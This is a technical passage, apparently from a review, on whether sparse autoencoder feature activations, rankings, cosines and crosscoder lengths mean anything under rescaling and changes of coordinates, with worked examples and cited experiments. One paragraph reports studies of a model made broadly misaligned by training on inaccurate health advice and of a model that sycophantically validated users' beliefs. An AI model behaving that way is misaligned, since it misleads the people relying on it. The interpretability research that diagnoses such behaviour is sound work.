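Naihin and Stambler also swapped the directions of random pairs of activations, which changed the host model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. This supports scoring by direction, but swapping directions will often move a vector further than swapping lengths, so a comparison of equally large changes would be fairer.

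### Do larger activations have larger effects?

Many of these problems arise when comparing SAEs or different ways of training them. An activation might still be a good guide to a latent's importance within one trained SAE with a known convention. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies neural networks trained to solve physical equations, argues that with unit-length columns "a larger code unambiguously means a stronger presence of the direction". This is true of the reconstruction, where doubling the activation doubles the latent's contribution, but it doesn't follow that the effect on the host model's output also doubles.

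The strongest evidence that larger activations have larger effects on the model's output comes from *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026). The paper measured how much the next-token probabilities changed when a single latent was set to zero in one TopK SAE on Pythia-410M. Across 303 such ablations, covering 57 latents, activation size had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the size of the change.

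The correlation is high partly because a longer edit usually does more. For a small edit Δh, the change in the probabilities, measured by KL divergence, is approximately

½·Δhᵀ·G·Δh

where the matrix G describes how sensitive the probabilities are to each direction. Removing a latent with activation z and a unit-length column d gives Δh = −z·d, so the change is about ½·z²·dᵀGd. The activation supplies z² but not dᵀGd, which differs between latents and between inputs. Predictions that included G had a correlation of 0.997 with the measured change.

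When two latents have activations of similar size, their directions can still make their effects differ. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared latents tied to a single token with random latents of similar activation at the same positions. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the single-token latents damaged the output scores more, even among the weakest quarter of activations, and the difference was larger among the strongest quarter. Activation size therefore mattered, but it could not explain why the single-token latents had more effect than the random ones.

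A preliminary experiment by Jack Lindsey in *Circuits Updates* supports the same conclusion. Lindsey set latents to zero or doubled their activations in a four-layer transformer, and compared the increase in loss with that from other changes of the same length. Changes along the latents' directions generally increased the loss more.

The size of a feature's activation is a poorer guide to its effect on one particular answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one latent raised this to 0.403. Removing another changed the activations by four times as much but barely affected the probability. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

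Guo and colleagues' larger experiments covered four host models. In ablations that changed the output, attribution correctly predicted the direction of the change 91–97% of the time, while a linear fit between activations and outputs did so 17–35% of the time. The fit used only the last token of each prompt, so it predicted no effect for latents that fired only earlier, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. A fit that used more positions mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects overall.

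Attribution assumes that an edit's effect grows in proportion to its size, so it is less reliable for large edits. When Guo and colleagues steered with small changes, attribution predicted the effects almost exactly. It was still useful for changes as large as a latent's maximum activation, but at five times that maximum, the effect per unit of change usually differed from the prediction by more than half.

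## Can features be ranked against each other?

Researchers rank texts by how strongly one latent fires on them, then read the top entries to decide what the latent stands for. They also rank many latents by their activations on one text to find the ones that matter most there. Only the second kind of ranking depends on the scale convention.

### Ranking texts and ranking latents

Multiplying all of a latent's activations by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. A French latent therefore fires most strongly on the same texts whatever its scale. But each latent can be rescaled independently, so rescaling can change which of two latents fires more strongly on a given text.

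Suppose L is a model output, such as the log-probability of the correct next token, and its gradient at the current activation is ∇L = (1, 0.1). Latent A has the decoder column (0.5, 0) and latent B has (0, 1).

| Quantity | Latent A | Latent B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 3 | A |
| Length of decoder column | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Length of contribution | 2 | 3 | B |
| Decoder column times gradient | 0.5 | 0.1 | A |
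| Attribution | 2.0 | 0.3 | A |

If we double B's encoder row and bias and halve its decoder column, its activation rises to 6 and B ranks above A, but its contribution and attribution stay the same. With unit-length decoder columns, activation equals the length of the contribution, and B again ranks above A. This ranking is well defined, but B's contribution is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it barely affects L.

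### Why attribution does not depend on the coordinates

The attribution of latent i is z_i·d_iᵀ∇L. Rescaling the latent by c leaves it unchanged, because (c·z_i)·(d_i/c)ᵀ∇L = z_i·d_iᵀ∇L.

Now let M be any invertible matrix that changes the activation from x to Mx, and suppose the later weights compensate. The new output function L′ then satisfies L′(Mx) = L(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives Mᵀ∇L′ = ∇L, so

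∇L′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀ∇L

If we transform the SAE to match, the activation z_i stays the same and the decoder column becomes M·d_i. The new attribution is

z_i·(M·d_i)ᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀ∇L = z_i·d_iᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀ∇L = z_i·d_iᵀ∇L

because Mᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀ is the identity. For example, let M multiply the first coordinate by 4. Latent A's column becomes (2, 0), and its contribution grows from 2 to 8, which is now longer than B's. But the gradient becomes (0.25, 0.1), so A's attribution is still 4 × 2 × 0.25 = 2.0.

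Attribution for a single coordinate, x_i·∂L/∂x_i, is less robust because a rotation can change it completely. If x = (1, 1) and the gradient is (1, −1), the two attributions are 1 and −1. Rotating the space by 45 degrees puts x along one axis and the gradient along the other, so both attributions become zero. Sweeney points out that reordering and flipping coordinates only reorders the attributions, because a sign flip affects both factors and cancels.

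The proof applies only to transformations of an existing SAE. A retrained SAE may have different latents, and even a small change to the dictionary can alter the ranking. If a ReLU SAE has a dead latent, we can halve latent A's encoder row and bias, then replace the dead latent with a copy of the modified A. Both copies have the same decoder column and an activation of 2, so the reconstruction and the L1 penalty don't change. But each copy has an attribution of only 1.0, so a third latent with 1.5 would move from second place to first. Feature splitting has a similar effect when an SAE spreads a concept over several latents. In this example, the copies' attributions still add up to the original 2.0.

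A feature's attribution also depends on the output chosen. Adding the same vector to every row of the final matrix shifts all logits equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can change the attribution to any single logit. Attribution to a log-probability, or to the difference between two logits, does not change.

Some versions of attribution lack the full invariance. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replace the latent's activation with a projection onto its decoder column. Their score is

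−(dᵀ∇L)·((x − x̄)ᵀd)

where L is the loss on a given completion and x̄ is the average activation. Because d appears twice, dividing the column by c divides the score by c². Fixing the column's length removes this problem, and rotations then leave the score unchanged, but stretching does not. With d = (0.6, 0.8) and x − x̄ = (2, 1), doubling the first coordinate and restoring the column to length 1 raises the score by 35%. The residual stream allows only rotations and one overall scale, so the formula is safe there.

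### Ablation measures the effect directly

Ablation removes a latent's contribution, changing x to x − z_i·d_i, and measures how much L changes. In transformed coordinates, the edited activation is Mx − z_i·M·d_i = M(x − z_i·d_i). The compensated model produces the same output from this activation as the original model does from x − z_i·d_i, so ablation effects are invariant under the same changes as attribution.

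Unlike attribution, ablation does not assume that the effect grows in proportion to the edit. Suppose the output is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and its input is 6, with one latent contributing 8 and everything else contributing −2. Removing the latent lowers the input to −2 and the output from 0.998 to 0.12. The curve is almost flat at 6, so attribution predicts a drop of only 0.02. But ablation takes more compute, because it needs a separate run of the host model for each latent, while one backward pass gives attributions for all of them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with 2 million latents, so they rely on attribution to choose candidates.

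Researchers also define ablation in different ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures the geometry of feature effects by running the host model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without one latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the reconstruction error and removes only the latent's contribution from the original activation. Both methods are invariant, but they run the model on different activations and may rank latents differently.

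The replacement value in an ablation matters for latents that never switch off, because their zero point is arbitrary. If we move 3 units of such a latent's activation into the decoder bias, setting the latent to zero removes 3 units less than before. Attribution measured from zero has the same problem. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this problem, because the shift does not change the activation's distance from its average.

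A model may use a feature even if ablating it has little effect. If L is the larger of two signals and each equals 1, removing either one changes nothing, while removing both lowers L to 0. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn about such redundant pathways. They also describe an experiment by Makelov and co-authors in which an edit changed the model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using. So even an exactly measured effect shows what the edit does, and is only indirect evidence about the original computation.

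### Frequency, variance and differences between datasets

Firing frequency doesn't change under rescaling, rotation or stretching, because none of them changes which latents are active. But it counts a weak activation as much as a strong one.

A ranking by variance explained asks how much worse the reconstruction becomes without each latent. If e is the current error, removing latent i raises the squared error by

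z_i²·‖d_i‖² + 2·z_i·eᵀd_i

Features can be ranked by how much the squared reconstruction error rises when each latent is removed. Rescaling a latent (multiplying its activation by a constant and dividing its decoder vector by the same constant) or rotating the activation space doesn't change this increase, but stretching the space along one coordinate can reverse the ranking. Suppose the reconstruction is exact, latent A contributes 2 along the first coordinate, and latent B contributes 3 along the second. Removing A adds 4 to the squared error, and removing B adds 9. If we multiply the first coordinate by 4, removing A adds 64, while removing B still adds 9.

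To find latents related to a behaviour, researchers often compare each latent's average activation on two datasets, such as toxic and harmless text. The size of the difference depends on the latent's scale, which is arbitrary. Giving every decoder column unit length fixes the scale, but the ranking then depends on how length is measured in the activation space. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the latent's activation avoids both problems.

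The table assumes that we transform the SAE along with the host model.

| Ranking of latents | Rescaling one latent | Rotating the space | Stretching the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation or mean difference, as stored | Can change | Same | Same |
| Activation or mean difference, with unit-length columns | Same | Same | Can change |
| Variance explained | Same | Same | Can change |
| Firing frequency, or its difference between datasets | Same | Same | Same |
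| Mean difference divided by standard deviation | Same | Same | Same |
| Projected attribution, with unit-length columns | Same | Same | Can change |
| Attribution | Same | Same | Same |
| Ablation effect | Same | Same | Same |

### How well do rankings predict effects?

An invariant ranking can still be a poor guide to how features affect the model's output. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, compared two rankings on reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. Removing the ten latents with the highest average activation left 92% of the answers correct, while removing the ten with the highest activation times gradient left 51%. With 30 latents removed, the figures were 75% and 38%. The gradient came from the model's own answer to each question, so the second ranking used information that the first did not.

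Shu and colleagues also replaced a question's top ten latents with those from another question about the same passage. The model then gave the other question's answer only 8.0% of the time when they chose latents by gradient, and only 4.6% when they chose by activation.

Guo and colleagues tested which score ranked the most effective latent first. They steered the host model with each candidate latent, adding its decoder direction at the scale of the latent's maximum activation, and made 28 comparisons across four models. Attribution ranked the latent with the largest effect first in 16 comparisons, a statistic based on how activations vary with the output did so in three, and the coefficient of a linear fit in one.

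They also prove that activations and outputs on natural prompts cannot, in general, determine the effect of an edit. For example, if two coordinates are always equal on natural prompts and the output depends only on the second, a linear fit to the first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing the first alone has no effect. More natural prompts would not help, because the two coordinates would still never vary separately, but the gradient provides the missing information.

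In their experiments, each group contained at most eleven similar prompts, so the activations within a group differed along at most ten directions. Typical steering edits lay almost entirely outside the space spanned by those directions. Larger groups would cover more directions, but only those along which activations vary across natural prompts.

Hoang and colleagues tested whether latents that activate with similar frequency and strength have similar effects. They studied layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs. For each of four tasks that require the model to follow a pattern in the prompt, they selected latents active on at least 90% of examples and checked that this held across different prompts. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of words and the model has to produce the right label. Removing the nine latents selected from the TopK SAE cut accuracy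 from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar frequency and average activation left it at 93.6%, averaged over 20 such groups of latents.

The selected latents did more damage than the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, with losses of 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. The frequency matching cannot have been perfect, because every latent that passed the frequency checks was already in the selected set. Still, small differences in frequency are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points.

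### Choosing latents for steering

A common way to steer a model is to rank latents by a statistic and use the top k. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested four such rankings: the difference in mean activation, the difference in firing frequency, a combination of the two, and mutual information (how much a latent's activation reveals about the behaviour). On a sentiment task, ranking by mutual information worked best of the four on Llama-2-7B (65.6% success) and worst on Gemma-2-2B (44.4%). Without steering, both models scored about 38%.

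Results did not improve steadily as k, the number of latents used, rose from 100 to 1,500. Liu and colleagues also tested 32 sets that each combined the top 50 latents with another 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets outperformed the original top 100. A few would probably do so by chance, so this is weak evidence against the ranking as a whole, but it suggests that the exact order near the cutoff matters little.

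*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates what a latent responds to from what it promotes. For each latent, it lists the 20 tokens that the decoder column favours most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. A latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear in this list. Its output score measures how much steering with the latent raises the probability of a listed token. In a sample of 100 latents per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few scored high on both. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

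Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a steered text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. The selection and the test use the same tokens, so some improvement was almost certain. The AxBench benchmark, which also scores fluency and instruction following, is a more independent test. On Gemma-2-9B, filtering by output score raised the AxBench result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, gains of 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered results with lower scores from an earlier study, not with their own unfiltered results.

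The output score measures a real effect, but it depends on a scale convention. The test adds ten times the largest activation of any latent on the prompt, so halving a latent's decoder column halves the size of the intervention. Using each latent's own maximum activation would remove this dependence.

Latents that pass an effect test can still need very different amounts of steering to produce the same change. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) chose 100 latents from a Gemma-2-2B SAE by their difference in firing frequency between harmful and neutral prompts, then checked that each affected the output. 88 latents needed steering coefficients between 2 and 10 to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points. The other 12 did not raise it that much even at 20.

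Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two lists of 100 latents in a study of a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health advice. The list based on attribution contained more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the list based on activation differences. The same was true for a second model that validated users' beliefs inappropriately. However, they built the attribution list by comparing good and bad completions from one model and the activation list by comparing two models, so the formula was not the only difference between the lists.

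### Effects that vary between prompts

A ranking on one prompt may not apply to another. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes across all logits. Of the 239 latents selected for the pattern-following tasks, only three had effects in a consistent direction. Consistent effects were at least as rare among latents related to facts about cities, with 5 of 7,715 for the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 for TopK and 6 of 1,750 for Matryoshka BatchTopK.

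These figures do not mean that the latents' usefulness varies as much. A latent that helps the model copy a word should raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and for "car" in another. Those effects point in different directions in logit space, but both favour the correct answer. An attribution ranking based on the correct answer could therefore be stable even when the direction of the effect changes.

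Averaging can also hide a latent's effect on a fixed output. If a latent raises L by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its average effect is 0 and its average absolute effect is 1. It would rank near the bottom by average effect but possibly near the top by average absolute effect.

### Does the same ranking return after retraining?

Even a ranking by exact ablation effects can produce a list that is specific to one SAE. In the five models that Delisle and Tan found worst affected, most of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no match in another training run. A single direction, PC1, holds at least 93% of the variance in each of these models. The problem is concentrated at the top of the ranking. In these models, lists of fewer than about 150 top-ranked latents matched less well on average than the whole dictionary. Across all latents, those with larger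 effects were slightly more reproducible (rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19).

The latents that jointly reconstruct the first principal component (PC1) make up about 1% of live latents, but account for 2 to 66 times as much of the total ablation effect as their number would predict. Excluding PC1-aligned latents from the ranking made the top of the list reproducible, and this did not require retraining the SAE. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 explains less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents, respectively, recurred even without the exclusion.

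## Can angles and lengths be compared between features, layers and models?

Researchers often ask whether two features are alike, whether a feature persists from one layer to the next, and whether fine-tuning gave a model features it lacked. They usually answer by computing the cosine between two feature vectors or the ratio of their lengths. The cosine is meaningful only if both vectors are expressed in the same coordinates, and the ratio only if both lengths are measured in the same unit.

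### Angles within one space

Suppose an invertible matrix M changes every activation from x to Mx, and we transform the SAE to match. Two decoder columns u and v become Mu and Mv, and their cosine becomes

uᵀ(MᵀM)v / √(uᵀ(MᵀM)u · vᵀ(MᵀM)v)

If M is a rotation combined with a scale factor c, then MᵀM is c² times the identity, and the c² cancels, so all angles stay the same. Any other M changes some angles. The table shows how the toy dictionary, with d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), changes when M doubles the first coordinate.

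| Pair | Original cosine | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| d1 and d2 | 0 | 0 |
| d1 and d3 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| d2 and d3 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The transformation changes the column most similar to d3 from d2 to d1, although the SAE still produces the same codes. A feature's nearest neighbours can therefore depend on the coordinates.

### The dispute over cosine similarity

The same problem arises in recommender systems, which often give each user and each item a vector and predict the user's interest from the dot product of the two. Engineers then use cosines between item vectors to find similar items. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that these cosines can be arbitrary. In their model, X is a table of users and items, the rows of B are the item vectors, and the rows of XA are the user vectors. One common training objective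 is

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The loss and the predictions depend on A and B only through the product ABᵀ, so we can multiply a column of A by any non-zero number and divide the same column of B by that number without changing either. But this stretches the space of item vectors, which changes the cosines between items. If the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of multipliers makes the cosine between every two different items exactly zero. Another choice gives the same predictions but quite different cosines.

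A second common objective replaces the penalty with λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²). If a column of XA has length p and the matching column of B has length q, multiplying the first by c and dividing the second by c makes their share of the penalty proportional to c²p² + q²/c². This is smallest when the rescaled columns have equal length, so training fixes c. The solution can then only be rotated, which doesn't change cosines. Steck and colleagues point out that a unique cosine need not be the best measure of similarity in meaning.

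Cain measured the effect of such stretching in two small image classifiers. The cosine between two inputs' activations changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. The stretching also replaced about 16% of each input's ten nearest neighbours. Cain reports this change as roughly 28%, which is one minus the Jaccard overlap (the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across the two lists). Two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.72 share about 8.4 entries. A stronger transformation, whose largest stretch was 20 times its smallest, changed the single nearest neighbour for 37% of inputs.

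Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the algebra but attributes the problem to the training objective. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the space usually can't be stretched without breaking that constraint. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because training has already introduced an arbitrary stretch.

Bouhsine overlooks some exceptions in the proof. Suppose all the items lie along (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71), which are perpendicular. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine has changed from 0 to 0.5. If enough items point in varied directions, no such rescaling can change the angles while keeping every length at 1, so the remedy should work in practice.

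### Which case does an SAE resemble?

SAE builders also hold decoder columns at length 1 during training, but this has a different effect from Bouhsine's remedy. In the recommender, the two sets of vectors are trained together, so constraining their lengths limits how their shared space can stretch. An SAE is trained on the activations of a host model that is already trained. If someone stretches that activation space and compensates in the host's later weights, a new SAE can still have unit-length columns, but at different angles. Whether the cosines are fixed therefore depends on which such changes are possible at that point in the host model.

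| Where the SAE reads | Closest case in the recommender | Cosines between columns |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, or the output a layer adds to it | Separate penalties: only rotations and one scale are free | Fixed |
| Layer input after the norm | Penalty on the product: each coordinate has a free scale | Depend on the stored gains |
| Values in an attention head | Penalty on the product, with any invertible map allowed | Depend on the stored weights |
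| Queries and keys with RoPE | Penalty on the product, with one free scale per pair of coordinates | Depend on the stored weights |
| ReLU or gated MLP neurons | Penalty on the product: each neuron has a free scale | Depend on the stored weights |
| GELU neurons | Neither: only reordering is free | Fixed |

Training gives the host model particular gains and weights, and retraining it with the same settings might give similar cosines. Steck and colleagues expect that in deep networks the regularisation at each layer implicitly sets the scales. A cosine measured after the norm would then partly reflect settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The convention of folding the gains into the next matrix avoids this, because the normalised vector then points in the same direction as the residual stream.

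The choice of scales can have practical effects. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* discusses KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys based on the cosines between them. Two versions of a model that compute the same function can have different cosines between keys, so KeyDiff may discard the keys of different tokens in each, and the compressed models would then no longer be equivalent.

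### The causal inner product

At the end of the model, one has to choose a metric. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the probability of word y after text x as proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)), where λ(x) is the final vector for the text and γ(y) is the word's row in the final matrix. For any invertible matrix A and any vector β, replacing γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x) changes every word's score by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. The model's outputs therefore fix the word vectors only up to an invertible affine map, meaning multiplication by an invertible matrix followed by a shift.

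A transformer with RMSNorm before the final matrix can stretch each coordinate separately, and this can change the angles between word vectors, even though the transformer can't produce every such A.

Park and colleagues choose a metric based on which concepts can vary independently. They represent a concept such as male/female by the direction shared by differences like γ("queen") − γ("king"). Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without changing the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed in both ways at once. A causal inner product has the form uᵀMv, with M symmetric and positive definite, and is zero for the directions of any two causally separable concepts.

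To find M, suppose the space has d dimensions and there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions form the columns of a matrix G. If we scale each direction to length 1 under the new metric, then

GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

Park and colleagues then assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any separable concept. For example, learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive

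Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors and D is an unknown diagonal matrix with positive entries. Setting D to the identity makes Cov(γ) equal to M⁻¹, so M is the inverse of the covariance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing D, which leaves d free numbers.

Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then taking an ordinary dot product. The result doesn't depend on the coordinates. If A transforms the vectors, the covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and

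(Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

If the covariance in the toy example is the identity, doubling the first coordinate changes the covariance to a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The ordinary cosine of d1 and d3 rises to 0.83, but their causal cosine stays at 0.6.

The metric can also convert between vectors that read a concept and vectors that write it. Multiplying a concept's word direction by M gives a vector for steering the text's representation.

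### Tests and criticism of the causal inner product

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, including verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and pairs of languages, using between 4 and 63 pairs of single-token words for each. For every concept except thing-to-part (such as "bus" and "seats"), differences between paired words aligned better with the concept's direction than differences between random words. Most concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but related ones, such as different verb forms, were not.

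They also used M to build steering vectors. After "Long live the", the model's top prediction was "king". A small step along the male-to-female vector changed the top prediction to "Queen", and a step three times as large removed "king" from the top five words. In a separate test, steering along this vector raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" but left the score of "King" relative to "king" unchanged.

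The ordinary dot product can still be useful despite these results. In Llama 2 7B, it also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular, which surprised Park and colleagues, though the causal version did better for some concepts. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary product did not reflect meaning. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* offers a possible reason why it sometimes works. Gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular, even though the training objective does not single out ordinary geometry.

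The main criticism is that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated experiments from a later paper by Park and co-authors, which applies the same kind of whitening to hierarchies of concepts, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Words for joy clustered around zero on the sadness axis, though one might expect opposites to have negative values. Random categories that mixed words like "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" gave similar plots to real categories. So did an untrained final matrix of random numbers.

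They explain this with two facts about high-dimensional spaces. First, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever they mean, if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are words, though real vocabularies usually have many more words than that. Second, random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in magnitude, which is 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions. Near-perpendicular concepts are therefore weak evidence of learned structure unless their cosines are clearly smaller than those of random concepts.

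This criticism affects the claims about perpendicular concepts more than the steering results, since near-perpendicularity alone would not make a vector turn "king" into "queen". It also matters for replications such as *When Language Representations Interact*, which studied 28 contrasts between languages in three models and found them largely separable under the same kind of metric. A comparison with random contrasts would show how much of that separation is due to the languages.

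The method also applies only to two-valued concepts that pairs of single-token words can express, according to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025). Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define "sycophancy" or "truthfulness" this way.

Park and colleagues do not extend the method to intermediate layers, where most SAEs are used. Ordinary cosines are consistent in the residual stream, but a researcher might choose another metric for other reasons. Cain suggests whitening the activations, which reduces the influence of directions with unusually large variance, such as those created by massive activations.

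Whitening the activations can change which features look alike. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and all others have a variance of 1, and two decoder columns point 30 degrees to either side of the high-variance direction. Their ordinary cosine is 0.5. Whitening divides the component they share by 10, so the cosine mostly reflects how they differ and becomes −0.94.

### Lengths in a crosscoder

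Comparing two models raises a different problem, because latents in separate SAEs have no natural pairing. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of latents for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as a variant of the SAE that can read several layers or several models at once. For a base model and a version fine-tuned for chat, it computes one code from both activations:

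z = ReLU(W_enc^base·x^base + W_enc^chat·x^chat + b_enc)

Each latent then has two decoder columns, d^base and d^chat, one for reconstructing each model's activations. The sparsity penalty for a latent is λz(‖d^base‖ + ‖d^chat‖). If a latent helps to reconstruct only one model's activations, its column for the other model should shrink to zero.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express the comparison as a number between 0 and 1:

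Δ = ½·(1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖))

They call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A latent is therefore chat-only when its base column is at most a fifth as long as its chat column.

Rescaling a latent does not affect Δ, because it divides both columns by the same number. Rotating just one of the models doesn't affect it either. But Δ does depend on the relative scale of the two residual streams. Doubling the chat model's whole stream would not change its behaviour, but it would double the length of every chat column. A latent with columns of equal length would move from 0.5 to 0.75, outside the shared range, though a column of length zero stays zero under any rescaling. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat model, which moved their whole distribution towards the chat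 side. Dividing each model's activations by their average length before training gives the two models a common unit.

### False chat-only latents

Even a length of zero does not prove that the base model lacks the feature. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can create false chat-only latents.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that whenever a feature is present, it adds a vector of length 0.8 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. If the latent's activation is 1 and λ is 0.4, the best length b for the base column minimises (0.2 − b)² + 0.4b, which gives b = 0. The same calculation gives a chat column of length 0.6. The true lengths would give Δ = 0.875, but the crosscoder gives Δ = 1, so the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

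The other is latent decoupling. Suppose both models have the same feature, with length 1 in each. One shared latent with activation 1 and two columns of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. The crosscoder could instead use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together, each with one column of length 1. The total penalty is again 2λ, and the reconstructions are identical. The loss is therefore the same whether the crosscoder represents the feature as shared or as two model-specific features. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity of 1.

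To detect both problems, they use a test called latent scaling. It takes a chat-only latent and asks what multiple of its contribution best fits the base model's activations. The best multiplier β^base minimises

Σ ‖β·z(x)·d^chat − h^base(x)‖²

summed over inputs x, where h^base(x) is the base model's activation. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β^base = Σ z(x)·(d^chat)ᵀh^base(x) / (‖d^chat‖²·Σ z(x)²)

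They compute β^chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio ν = β^base/β^chat. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, if the feature points the same way in both models and nothing else interferes, β^base is 0.33 and β^chat is 1.33, so ν is 0.25, which recovers the relative size that the penalty had hidden.

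Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction errors shows whether shrinkage left the feature out of the base reconstruction. Replacing them with the reconstructions shows whether other latents already represent it there. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

They applied the test to layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using crosscoders with about 100 active latents. With the L1 penalty, Δ classified 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most of them failed the test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, and their error ratios reached about 0.5. Crosscoders that another group trained independently with an L1 penalty showed similar effects.

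A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK had far fewer of these problems. BatchTopK does not penalise column length directly, so it puts less pressure on small columns to vanish. It also limits the number of active latents, so using two to describe one shared feature wastes one of them. Fewer latents counted as chat-only under Δ, but those that did had ratios close to zero for the errors, and their ratios for the reconstructions did not overlap with those of shared latents. They included latents for false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing a request. Δ also picked out latents that help to account for differences between the two models' predictions, whereas with the L1 penalty latent scaling was needed to find them.

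Unlike Δ, latent scaling requires the two models to share coordinates, because it takes the dot product of a chat column with a base activation. Rotating the base model alone would leave its behaviour and every Δ unchanged, but latent scaling would then make shared features look chat-specific. Fine-tuning usually leaves the coordinates almost unchanged, as Sweeney found for Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version. For separately trained models, latent scaling would be meaningless unless they were aligned first.

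Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic report a related problem in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, where features exclusive to one model tended to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead start with an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning, train it further, and look at how its features change. This method does not compare column lengths between models.

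### Comparing layers

In a standard transformer, all layers of the residual stream share the same coordinates, so we can compare feature directions at different layers with an ordinary cosine.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. Each latent had a separate decoder column for each layer, so it could point in different directions at different layers. Most directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the columns remained long. Requiring a feature to keep the same direction across layers would therefore miss some features that continue to fire on the same inputs.

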